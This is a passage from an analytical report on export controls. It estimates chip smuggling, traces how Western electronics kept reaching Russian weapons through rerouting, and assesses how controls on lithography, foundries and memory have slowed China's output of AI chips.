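Recorded imports can also exceed recorded exports. An analysis in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, compares the $3.8 billion in servers that China recorded importing from Malaysia over two years with the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded exporting. Smuggling would explain such a gap if sellers hid the servers on the way out and buyers declared them on the way in. Part of the gap can be innocent, because when a dealer in a third country buys and resells a server, Malaysia may record an export to that country while China records an import from Malaysia.

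### What the extra price can and cannot show

Estimating the extra price requires a normal price for comparison, but not a count of smuggled goods. In the invented example, the normal price was the $1,000 that everyone else pays. If the smugglers' supplier charges its other customers $800, the premium over that price is 213% instead of 150%.

The choice of comparison makes a large difference in real data. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia paid China about 300% more in 2025 than China's other customers did, but that Russia's premium over world prices across all suppliers was below 50% for most of the war. Either figure could be reported as "the" cost of the controls, though they measure different things.

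Quality is a further problem, because one customs code can cover good and bad versions of a product. Suppose the banned country also imports 10,000 inferior chips at $400 each, under the same code as the smuggled ones. The average price is then $1,450, which looks like a premium of only 45%, although buyers of the better chip still pay 150% more. Similarly, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that Russia's switch to cheaper and probably worse suppliers partly hid price rises by existing ones. They estimated that transport and insurance costs rose by about 3% on average, and attributed most of the rest of the price increase to sellers' higher profit margins.

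Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From Sanctions to Price Surges*, compared the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion to separate the effect of sanctions from general inflation. Unit prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, which they took as strong evidence that sanctions had limited Russia's access. That conclusion is reasonable if quantities also fell, but a price rise alone isn't enough, because a rich buyer may pay $2,500 a chip and still get all it wants. A low premium is also ambiguous, since it may mean that smuggling is easy or that few people want the product.

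### Counting sellers on the grey market

Where smuggled goods are sold openly, researchers can estimate the flow by multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each one sells. Suppose the country under the ban has 100 dealers who each sell 80 smuggled chips a year, or 8,000 in total. This figure leaves out buyers who arrange their own smuggling. If dealers handle 80% of the trade, the full flow is 8,000 ÷ 0.8 = 10,000 chips a year.

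All three inputs are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the errors. The total is 1,000 chips if 40 dealers sell 20 each, and 100,000 if 200 dealers sell 400 each.

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites for controlled AI chips and checked each listing by hand. They warned that some listings were probably fake or counterfeit, which makes the estimate too high, and that large buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers, which makes it too low. Several dealers may also advertise the same stock. A listing shows what a dealer claims to have on one day, so estimating a yearly flow also requires guessing how quickly the stock sells.

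Researchers usually express the uncertainty by having a computer draw each input at random thousands of times and reporting the spread of the totals. They must also decide whether dealers' sales rise and fall together. Treating each dealer's sales as independent makes the total look too certain, because high and low values cancel out, while applying one random average to all dealers makes the range unrealistically wide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates chip smuggling into China, assumes that dealers' sales vary partly together and partly independently.

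### Dividing detected cases by a guess

Court cases and press investigations often give specific quantities, but only for the smuggling that someone noticed. To estimate the total, researchers divide the detected amount by the share they think is detected:

total smuggled = detected amount ÷ detection rate

Suppose investigators have found 2,500 smuggled chips in the invented country. The table shows how three guesses about the detection rate change the estimated total and the measures that depend on it.

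| Detection rate | Total smuggled | Share of world sales | Smuggled share of new supply | Compared with earlier imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25,000 | 2.5% | 91% | 63% |
| 25% | 10,000 | 1% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 3,125 | 0.3% | 56% | 8% |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the control has cut imports by little more than a third if the detection rate is 10%, and by more than nine tenths if it is 80%. Mistakes in guessing the rate matter most at the low end. Lowering the guess from 25% to 10% adds 15,000 chips to the estimate, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes only 6,875.

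Epoch AI uses these rates in the main text of its chip study, with 25% as the middle guess and 10% to 80% as the likely range. A note to the study gives the upper end as 60%, which would raise the lowest total in the table to 4,167. The middle guess draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that detection is more likely for chips than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips, and smugglers who were never caught may work differently from those who were.

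The detected amount can also be too high, because some allegations are false and some diverted goods never reach the banned country. If this applies to a fifth of the 2,500 chips, the correct detected amount is 2,000, and a detection rate of 25% gives a total of 8,000. The detected amount is therefore not a strict minimum, although a careful count is usually too low. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents from a six-month period, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the true volume.

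Detection rates also change over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. If the government hires more investigators and the number of smuggled chips detected doubles from 2,500 to 5,000, smuggling may have doubled, or it may have stayed at 10,000 chips while the detection rate rose from 25% to 50%.

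## How well did controls keep ordinary electronics out of Russian weapons?

The controls on Russia are the best-documented test of restricting mass-produced parts. Ukrainian investigators have taken apart captured and downed weapons throughout the war, and outside researchers could get detailed Russian customs records until the end of 2023.

### What the coalition banned

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments restricted some exports, mainly to hold back its oil and gas industry. The controls that followed the full-scale invasion of February 2022 had the more urgent aim of weakening the Russian army during the war. The coalition behind them consists of the EU and eleven other governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China, India and Turkey never joined.

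Egorov and colleagues compiled the bans by hand and found about 72,000 banned combinations of exporting country and product. By July 2024 these combinations covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value, but more than 80% of its pre-war imports were products that at least one government had banned. Russia could therefore turn to countries that still allowed the sale for much of what it needed.

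Officials could not watch all these products equally closely, so they concentrated on the common high-priority list. The list had 45 customs codes in September 2023 and now has 50, sorted into tiers. The top tier is integrated circuits, or chips, which Russia does not make for itself and which come from a limited number of manufacturers. Lower tiers include radio and satellite-navigation equipment, simple electronic components, digital cameras, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools.

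Customs codes classify products by type, not by how buyers use them. The code for processors and controllers covers chips for washing machines and for missiles, and the same chip may work in both.

### Foreign parts in the weapons

The KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics has published the longest series of studies on Russia's access to these goods. In *Russia's Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components*, Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues (2023) analysed 58 weapons captured in Ukraine, including drones, missiles, armoured vehicles and artillery, and found 1,057 foreign components, mainly microchips and processors.

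By January 2024 Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had listed 2,797 foreign parts from Russian weapons. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) sorted them by the home country of the company behind each part. American companies accounted for 72%, all coalition countries together for 95%, and China for 4%. Ukrainian experts who dismantled the weapons saw no clear sign that Russia was replacing advanced Western parts with Russian or Chinese ones.

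Some of those parts may have entered Russia before the ban, but that explanation has become less plausible with time. According to Euromaidan Press' *62 of the 140 foreign parts in this Russian missile were American* (2026), an Iskander ballistic missile that Russia fired at the Kyiv region on 10 July 2026 contained more than 140 foreign components. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said most of them were made recently.

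On a portal called War and Sanctions, Ukraine's military intelligence service lists the components it considers relevant to Russian weapons production. Such a list is most useful for choosing which goods to look for in trade records, which is how Egorov and colleagues used it.

### How far imports fell

The 2024 study by Bilousova and colleagues used transaction-level Russian import records. It tracked the goods on the high-priority list and a wider set of "critical components", which the researchers defined using 485 codes more detailed than the list's. The wider set left out some listed goods with mostly civilian uses, such as smartphones, and added goods that Russian industry needs.

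| Period | High-priority goods, per month | Critical components, per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | $2.29 billion |

Russia's imports of critical components almost halved when the controls began, but imports of high-priority goods were back at their old level within half a year. In the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported $22.23 billion of critical components, a monthly rate 28.8% below the pre-war average. The study reported a fall of only 10% for high-priority goods, but its ten-month total of $8.77 billion implies a fall of about 15%.

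Comparing later imports with the pre-war average makes the controls look more effective than they were. Russia stocked up in the last three months of 2021, when it bought $1.59 billion of high-priority goods a month. Without those three months, the pre-war average drops to about $0.89 billion a month, roughly the same as its monthly imports in 2023. Imports of the wider set of critical components still fell by about a fifth after the same adjustment, but a quarter of that set was car parts, so it reflects Russian industry in general more than the arms factories.

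The newest figures look much better for the controls. In their July 2026 tracker, Risinger and Hilgenstock estimated that the value of high-priority imports had fallen by more than half and had stayed down for a long period. China's share had risen from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

Much of the difference from the 2024 study probably comes from the data, since the tracker relies on exporters' reports instead of Russian records. In the April 2026 edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock acknowledge that this method undercounts the trade and that China and Hong Kong appear to be important sources of the gap. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023, publishes no product-level figures. Imports may also have fallen after 2023, but these figures cannot show how much of the difference comes from a real decline and how much from undercounting.

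The tracker's figures are also incomplete after October 2025, and trade has picked up since. *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that Chinese exports to Russia grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion. That figure covers all goods, and nobody has yet shown how much of the increase was in controlled ones.

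Egorov and colleagues estimate that total imports of sanctioned products fell 27% through 2023. Their estimate is more reliable than either simple comparison because it accounts for wartime shocks that also hit unsanctioned goods. The estimated fall was larger when they used exporters' records instead of Russian ones, as one would expect if exporters underreport.

But Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of the goods that matter most, the components that Ukrainian intelligence had identified as relevant to weapons production. If anything, imports of these components rose relative to other goods. Russia kept getting them, though it might have bought even more without the controls, because the war raised demand for them.

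Emlinger and Lefebvre reached a similar result by comparing, for each product, the volume Russia lost from sanctioning countries between 2021 and 2023 with the volume it gained from others. Other countries made up the whole loss for 37% of sanctioned products, and for between two thirds and three quarters of the products on the high-priority list. These shares count a minor type of bearing as much as the processors in a missile. Because they are based on volume, they also treat a ton of poor bearings as equal to a ton of good ones.

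Russia has had more trouble replacing chips than mechanical parts. Before the war, most of its top-tier chips came from the Netherlands. Hong Kong has since become the largest source, but according to the tracker's figures, its shipments hardly make up for the Dutch ones alone. Russia turned to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand for bearings and optical parts, and its imports of these have probably declined little.

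### New routes for the same goods

The 2024 KSE study traced high-priority goods from the company that designed each product to the place from which it was shipped to Russia. These are the shares of the $8.77 billion of these goods that Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023.

| Stage of the supply chain | Coalition countries | China |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company behind the product | 43.9% | 41.0% |
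| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% | 38.0% |
| Last place of shipment | 4.8% | 53.2% |

Customs officers in the coalition could have inspected only the 4.8% that left from their own territory. Hong Kong handled much of the rest, with 30.9% of final sales and 22.7% of shipments. Intel's products were worth $351 million, more than any other company's. Bilousova and colleagues caution that such trade does not prove a violation, because the rules had many exemptions.

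Russian customs forms record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made, so Egorov and colleagues could distinguish rerouting from substitution. A German part that arrives from Turkey has been rerouted, while a Turkish part is a substitute. Imports of sanctioned products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150% relative to other goods. Rerouting accounted for almost all of the increase, and about two thirds of it was goods made in the sanctioning countries. These figures understate how much Western technology kept arriving, because an American company's chip made in China counts as Chinese. The new routes replaced about half of the lost direct trade.

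Some components reach Russian weapons by short routes. The Kyiv Independent and partner newsrooms found that a tiny Austrian sensor for precise motion control went to a company in Hong Kong and later turned up in Ukraine inside a long-range drone launched from Russia. Other goods passed through Russia's southern neighbours. Emlinger and Lefebvre report that Armenia's exports of sanctioned products to Russia rose by 1,012% and Turkey's by 224%. For some products, such as radio navigation equipment, Armenia's exports to Russia rose along with its imports from sanctioning countries.

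The Armenian percentage increase is large partly because the trade was small before. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that the coalition's former sales to Russia moved on a large scale to Russia's customs union partners, which include Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. But they found a suspicious increase in shipments of network equipment to those countries, chiefly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia.

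Supply routes can open and close quickly, as happened in India. In 2023 Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million a month of one tier of listed electronics there. Purchases reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. In July a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned India's banking association that banks handling sensitive trade with Russia risked sanctions of their own. Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade may have contributed to the fall, but Risinger and Hilgenstock treat the threat as the main cause. The threat did not depend on tracing individual parts. Central Asian governments also changed course after similar warnings.

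### What Russia pays

The import totals are in dollars, so they hide any fall in quantity that came with higher prices.

Korhonen and Simola, at the Bank of Finland's institute, found that the value of China's bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price per bearing doubled. Tapered roller bearings, which carry heavy loads, nearly quadrupled in price.

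Across all sanctioned products, the median Chinese price to Russia rose by 87% over the same period (Ma 2025, *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*). Press accounts compare this with a 9% rise, but they differ on which prices rose by 9%. Ma says it was the prices Russia paid other countries, while The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) says it was the prices of similar goods shipped to other countries. If Ma is right, Russia could escape most of the increase by avoiding Chinese sellers. If The Moscow Times is right, Chinese sellers singled Russia out, which fits the study's finding that Turkish prices to Russia rose by 25% to 55% compared with Turkey's other exports.

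Emlinger and Lefebvre found an even steeper rise for goods on the high-priority list. Prices from countries outside the coalition went up by 122%, and the cost of shipping and insuring those goods by 53%. These estimates compare the same product from the same country across buyers, so a general rise in world prices cannot explain the increases.

In 2025, Russia paid roughly 300% more than China's other customers, but part of this premium predates the war. Russia already paid more in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. The premium doubled in 2023, when China began to sell Russia much more. The overall premium across suppliers has recently declined, and Risinger and Hilgenstock do not yet know why. They also warn that results depend strongly on how one treats outliers and combines different products.

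Before the war, Russia bought most of its computer-controlled machine tools from coalition countries and paid only a modest premium for Chinese ones. It now has almost no suppliers outside China, and the Chinese premium has settled near 300%. Yet machine tools are the only tier of the list in which Russian imports have grown since the controls began. Arms factories need these machines to cut precise metal parts, and Russia paid the higher price to get them.

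### Why the parts kept coming

Stockpiles explain part of the early leakage. Dutch shipments of top-tier chips to Russia rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, two months before the invasion. The 2023 study by Bilousova and colleagues cites research that Russia kept enough stock for about three years of production for its long-term contracts. Wartime production would have used this up faster, and stockpiles cannot account for recently made parts in a missile fired in 2026.

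Intermediaries were easy to replace. The fifteen largest sellers of high-priority goods in 2023 together supplied only about 14% of the total. Setting up a trading company is cheap, so when one is blacklisted, another can take over its customers. Arms makers rarely appeared as buyers in the customs records, and coalition governments did not all blacklist the same Russian importers. The US had sanctioned some of the largest, but the EU and the UK had not.

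China's absence from the coalition mattered more than any smuggling technique. China controls some drone parts but did not adopt the coalition's rules, so its factories, which make many of the listed goods, can sell them to Russia without breaking any such rule. Russia took an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of high-priority goods even before the war, and China buys so many of these goods that re-exports to Russia don't show up in the totals. Leaked parts may therefore be a tiny share of coalition exports even if they meet most of what Russian arms makers need.

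Manufacturers lose track of ordinary parts early. They sell to distributors, who sell to smaller distributors and websites, and a buyer can order a small batch for what looks like a civilian product. Christopher Cytera, a semiconductor executive writing for CEPA, a policy institute, argues that makers know far less about the end user once parts leave the first distributors. *European components still found in Russian weapons* (Zander, 2026) reported that EU companies whose parts turned up in Russian missiles and drones insisted that they follow the rules. They may well be right, because their own sales to distributors can be lawful.

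Even perfect record-keeping by manufacturers would miss some parts. Ukrainian experts cited by CEPA judged about 70% of the Western-branded parts in the drones they examined to be genuine products made for lawful markets. The rest came through grey channels and included counterfeits and extra chips that contract factories made without telling the brand's owner.

The law also had gaps, because most coalition members had no equivalent of the US foreign-direct product rule for goods made abroad. In 2023, more than a quarter of Russia's high-priority imports were made for coalition companies in factories outside the coalition. The KSE researchers recommended that other members adopt a similar rule and that governments fine companies that fail to check their distributors. A commentary in Euromaidan Press went further, arguing that the EU should stop selling the listed goods to countries that systematically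 re-export them to Russia. That would stop the goods before resale, but it would also end sales of them to honest buyers in those countries.

### Did the controls weaken Russia's war effort?

Export controls did not stop Russia from producing weapons. By Ukrainian government estimates, Russia made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and about 115 by the end of 2023. It launched 108 attack drones in January 2023 and 623 in December. Kuzio argues in *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* that the arms industry has expanded since 2022 because the sanctions still don't cover many of its suppliers, chemicals and dual-use technologies. It is unclear how much Russia would have produced without the controls, because the government also increased military spending and moved factories to round-the-clock work.

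The evidence that the controls did harm comes largely from Russian companies' financial accounts. Egorov and colleagues compared firms that had imported later-banned goods before the war with firms that had not. The exposed firms' revenue fell by about 14% relative to the others, and by nearly 18% in science and technology. The value of their government contracts fell by 31%, and their suppliers and customers lost sales as well. Firms that had worked on military contracts suffered about as much as the rest. Competitors in the same industries did not make up the lost output.

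These losses are relative, so the arms industry could still have been growing. A firm counts as military in the study if it ever had a military contract, so the group includes many companies that mostly do other work. The state could also reserve scarce parts for the weapons it needed most, leaving other users short.

Russia's missile factories need few foreign parts compared with what the country imports. If each of the 115 missiles Russia made in a month contained 140 foreign parts, as the Iskander of July 2026 did, the factories would need about 16,000 parts a month. At an average of $100 each, a high estimate for ordinary chips, the parts would cost $1.6 million, less than 0.2% of the high-priority goods that Russia imported each month in 2023. Even if imports fell by 90%, the missile factories would have enough parts as long as they were supplied first. Paying four times the normal price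 would add about $42,000 to the cost of each missile, a small amount for a ballistic missile.

Drones and vehicles need far more parts in total, and the evidence of shortages comes mainly from early in the war. Russia's only tank manufacturer, Uralvagonzavod, stopped work in March 2022 because it had run out of components, mainly bearings. Turkey became Russia's largest supplier of bearings that year, and by mid-2023 the plant was working 24 hours a day. Even then, most tanks lacked a modern thermal sight, according to Russian press reports cited in the 2023 KSE study. Analysts also took Russia's firing of air-defence missiles at ground targets as a sign that it was short of better missiles. This evidence is weaker because an army may fire old missiles to get rid of them.

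A July 2025 KSE report, as summarised in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, found that Russia's arms industry still relied on foreign suppliers, fragile logistics and civilian firms that no government had sanctioned. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola 2026) concludes that sanctions have limited the money and technology available for the war and could still be tightened, but cannot replace military and financial support for Ukraine. Controls on bearings delayed a tank factory by months, while controls on machine tools mostly raised prices and moved sales to a supplier over whom the coalition has little influence.

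## How well have controls held where chips are made?

Russia could replace many of its suppliers because China sold similar goods and never joined the coalition. But ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and it says it has never sold one to China. Controls have held less well at the next stages of the supply chain, where foundries and memory makers ship millions of units a year to many customers.

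### Why the best lithography machines are hard to divert

ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines cost about $250 million each and weigh around 180 tons, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. ASML sells a few dozen a year to a handful of chipmakers. Its engineers spend months assembling each one in a factory the customer has built for it, and they service the machine for as long as it runs. A missing machine would be easy to notice because the machines are at a small number of known sites, and whoever took it would have to run it without ASML's engineers, spare parts or software updates.

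Nobody has publicly reported a complete extreme ultraviolet machine in China, but a project there has reportedly obtained parts and recruited engineers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, which carried the report. The team included former ASML engineers who worked under false names, and *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, from heise online, names a former head of ASML's light-source technology among the recruits. The team reportedly used components from ASML's older and newer machines. The confidentiality clauses in ASML's contracts are difficult to enforce in China.

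The prototype is still years from production. ASML needed nearly two decades to bring the technology to commercial use in 2019, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have production machines of this kind until after 2030.

### What older machines can still make

Chinese chipmakers rely on the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which shine light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. A standard formula gives the width of the narrowest lines a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

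width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion machine uses 193-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35, so its limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. For a standard extreme ultraviolet machine, the limit is 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or about 10 nanometres.

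A chipmaker can get below 36 nanometres by printing half the lines, then shifting the pattern slightly and printing the rest in the gaps. This takes more machine time, and each extra exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the last, which is why the US control list covers alignment as well as line width. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML's NXT:1980 immersion machine could make 7-nanometre-class chips, a generation that TSMC first sold in 2018. ASML could still ship that model to China, even to some factories run by SMIC, the country's leading foundry.

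SMIC's densest process now fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. A larger share of SMIC's chips are also defective. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips of 137 square millimetres are good, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 12% of chips of 800 square millimetres would be good. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has responded by making its pieces of silicon smaller, going from about 665 to 400 square millimetres for its 2026 chips. In this example, that would raise the good share from 18% to 35%. SMIC is also slower. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei AI chip takes about eight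 months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

Chinese companies have also bought equipment ahead of the rules, so most of the equipment behind China's advanced chips did not have to be smuggled. Patel and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which Washington announces a control and American toolmakers stop selling, while Japan and the Netherlands follow about six months later or not at all. Chinese buyers use the interval to order years' worth of machines. Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. CXMT, China's main memory maker, stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, though the United States had not done so by September 2025. China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's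 *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*.

China has now begun to make immersion machines too. Potkin reported in July 2026, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was leading production and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin's source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that a chipmaker needs tools that stay accurate over thousands of wafers, which a handful of early machines cannot demonstrate.

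### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

Huawei has been on the US Entity List since before 2020, and the foreign direct product rule stops TSMC from making chips for it without a licence. TSMC says it ended all shipments to Huawei in mid-September 2020. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, a data-centre AI chip, and found a die (a single piece of silicon that does some or all of a chip's computing) from TSMC.

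The Japan Times (2025) reports that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Taiwan News reports that in November of that year, the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop selling Chinese customers chips of the 7-nanometre class or more advanced that could be used for AI.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC dies through Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies, which implies a price of about $170 each. They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C, which has two dies. If every 2024 chip had one die, the chips from both years needed about two million dies. The TSMC dies could have covered all of them, with room for packaging losses, although SMIC supplied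 some of the dies Huawei actually used.

The $500 million was about half a percent of TSMC's roughly $90 billion revenue in 2024, yet it bought enough silicon for two years of Huawei's AI chips.

In April 2025 two people familiar with the case told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the unauthorised sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. Applied to the Epoch AI figure, that limit also gives $1 billion. The department had not formally charged TSMC then. Its earlier penalties were milder. In 2023 Seagate paid $300 million for sending Huawei hard drives worth $1.1 billion, a penalty of 27% of their value. Even a $1 billion fine would cost TSMC little more than 1% of a year's revenue, and Huawei would keep the dies.

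A foundry is nonetheless in a better position to catch a front company than a distributor of ordinary electronics is. It makes each chip to order and holds the full design, so it can ask why a small customer needs hundreds of thousands of large AI dies. Patel and colleagues think the screening is still too weak. They believe Huawei has had TSMC make a server processor on a more advanced process than the Ascend dies. TSMC says it has always complied with the rules.

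### The memory bought before the deadline

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and China obtained most of its stock lawfully. BIS announced its control on this memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. The press had discussed the coming rule for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks, seven million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Including other suppliers, the total came to about 13 million.

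Each 910C needs 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. The seven million stacks sold in the last month alone were enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei shipped in all of 2025. Notice periods let companies finish existing contracts, but in these few weeks suppliers sold enough memory for more than a year of the production that the rule was meant to prevent. The sales came before the deadline, so the government had no violation to punish.

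Some memory also reached China after the deadline. Epoch AI estimates the amount from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory, and calls the estimate highly speculative. It assumes that the smuggled memory was priced at $15 a gigabyte and that four fifths of it went to Huawei, which would be enough for about 80,000 Huawei chips in 2026.

### How many AI chips China makes

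Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The estimate starts from the memory available for each chip model.

| Model | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, probably Chinese-made memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory from the stockpile, with some help from smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
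| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Epoch AI compares these chips with Nvidia's in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimate. An Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100, so the 1.07 million chips of that type provide some 540,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves about 340,000 for the 910C. Together, the 910Cs and the 950DTs with smuggled memory provide more than two fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and both depend on foreign memory that the control was supposed to stop.

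These are comparisons on paper. Nvidia's software is more mature, so its chips probably do more useful work than the figures suggest. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. One of its systems connects 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans systems of 8,192.

Huawei also found a way around its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 because Chinese factories could supply enough of this memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 of them. They were roughly right about the memory supply but underrated Huawei's ability to work around it. Huawei designed the 950PR to do without high-bandwidth memory. The chip is for the first stage of running a language model, when the model processes the user's whole prompt. This stage takes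 a lot of calculation, but slow memory matters less than in the second stage, when the model generates its answer piece by piece and its weights must be fetched from memory again and again. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the older 910C.

Estimates of Huawei's share of the Chinese market vary more than those of its output. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the brokerage Bernstein that Huawei will have about 50% and Nvidia about 8%, while The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* reports estimates that Huawei will have 60% by the end of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that its share in China has fallen to zero, but Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter. Huawei expects its AI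 chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion.

A larger home-market share is weak evidence that China is catching up. If Nvidia stops selling in China, Huawei's share rises even if it makes no more chips. Sales figures also tend to leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Do the controls speed up substitution?

According to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), ASML has argued that cutting China off would speed up the development of Chinese chipmaking equipment and so defeat the purpose of the controls. About a fifth of ASML's sales are at stake in China, but the mechanism it describes is real. A Chinese foundry has little reason to use an unproven local machine while it can buy from ASML. Once it can't, the local maker gains a customer, income and feedback on faults. Huawei has bought over $9 billion of tools, partly to copy them,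 and its equipment affiliate SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion.

Software may improve in the same way. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese AI company DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. If controls keep Nvidia's chips away, more Chinese developers will have to work through such failures, and Huawei will learn from them.

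The main reply is that China was trying to replace foreign suppliers anyway. The government set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the broad US controls, and its lithography programme began even earlier. The new immersion machines also appeared while Chinese factories could still buy many of ASML's, so a complete ban did not prompt them. Customers' willingness to buy Chinese products also does not give suppliers the machines or memory they lack. Patel and colleagues report that, in recent trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the memory controls, which suggests that Chinese officials considered them harmful.

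Patel and colleagues also estimate that, with enough memory, Huawei could have made about 1.2 million chips in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than five million in 2026 if all of China's advanced chip capacity went to Ascend. The second figure is an upper limit, since phone makers and other chip designers need some of that capacity, but it is more than three times what Epoch AI now expects for 2026.

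Over a longer period, the two sides disagree about how fast China's own supply can grow. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times its domestic memory supply, worth over $40 billion, would raise that share only to about 11%. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production in 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But a country does not need to match Nvidia to train a capable model, and 12 million H100-equivalents would be about half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

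Chinese firms have put particular effort into the stages that the controls don't cover. Huawei plans to get round its lack of advanced lithography by stacking two layers of circuits, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching AI chips in 2030. Most of the machines for bonding the layers need no export licence. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits by 2028, so the technique may not put Huawei ahead, but it makes lithography controls less effective at limiting chip density.

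On this evidence, controls on equipment and memory have considerably slowed China's output of AI chips, but have also given Chinese toolmakers more customers. So far, the slowdown is easier to see than the toolmakers' gain. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

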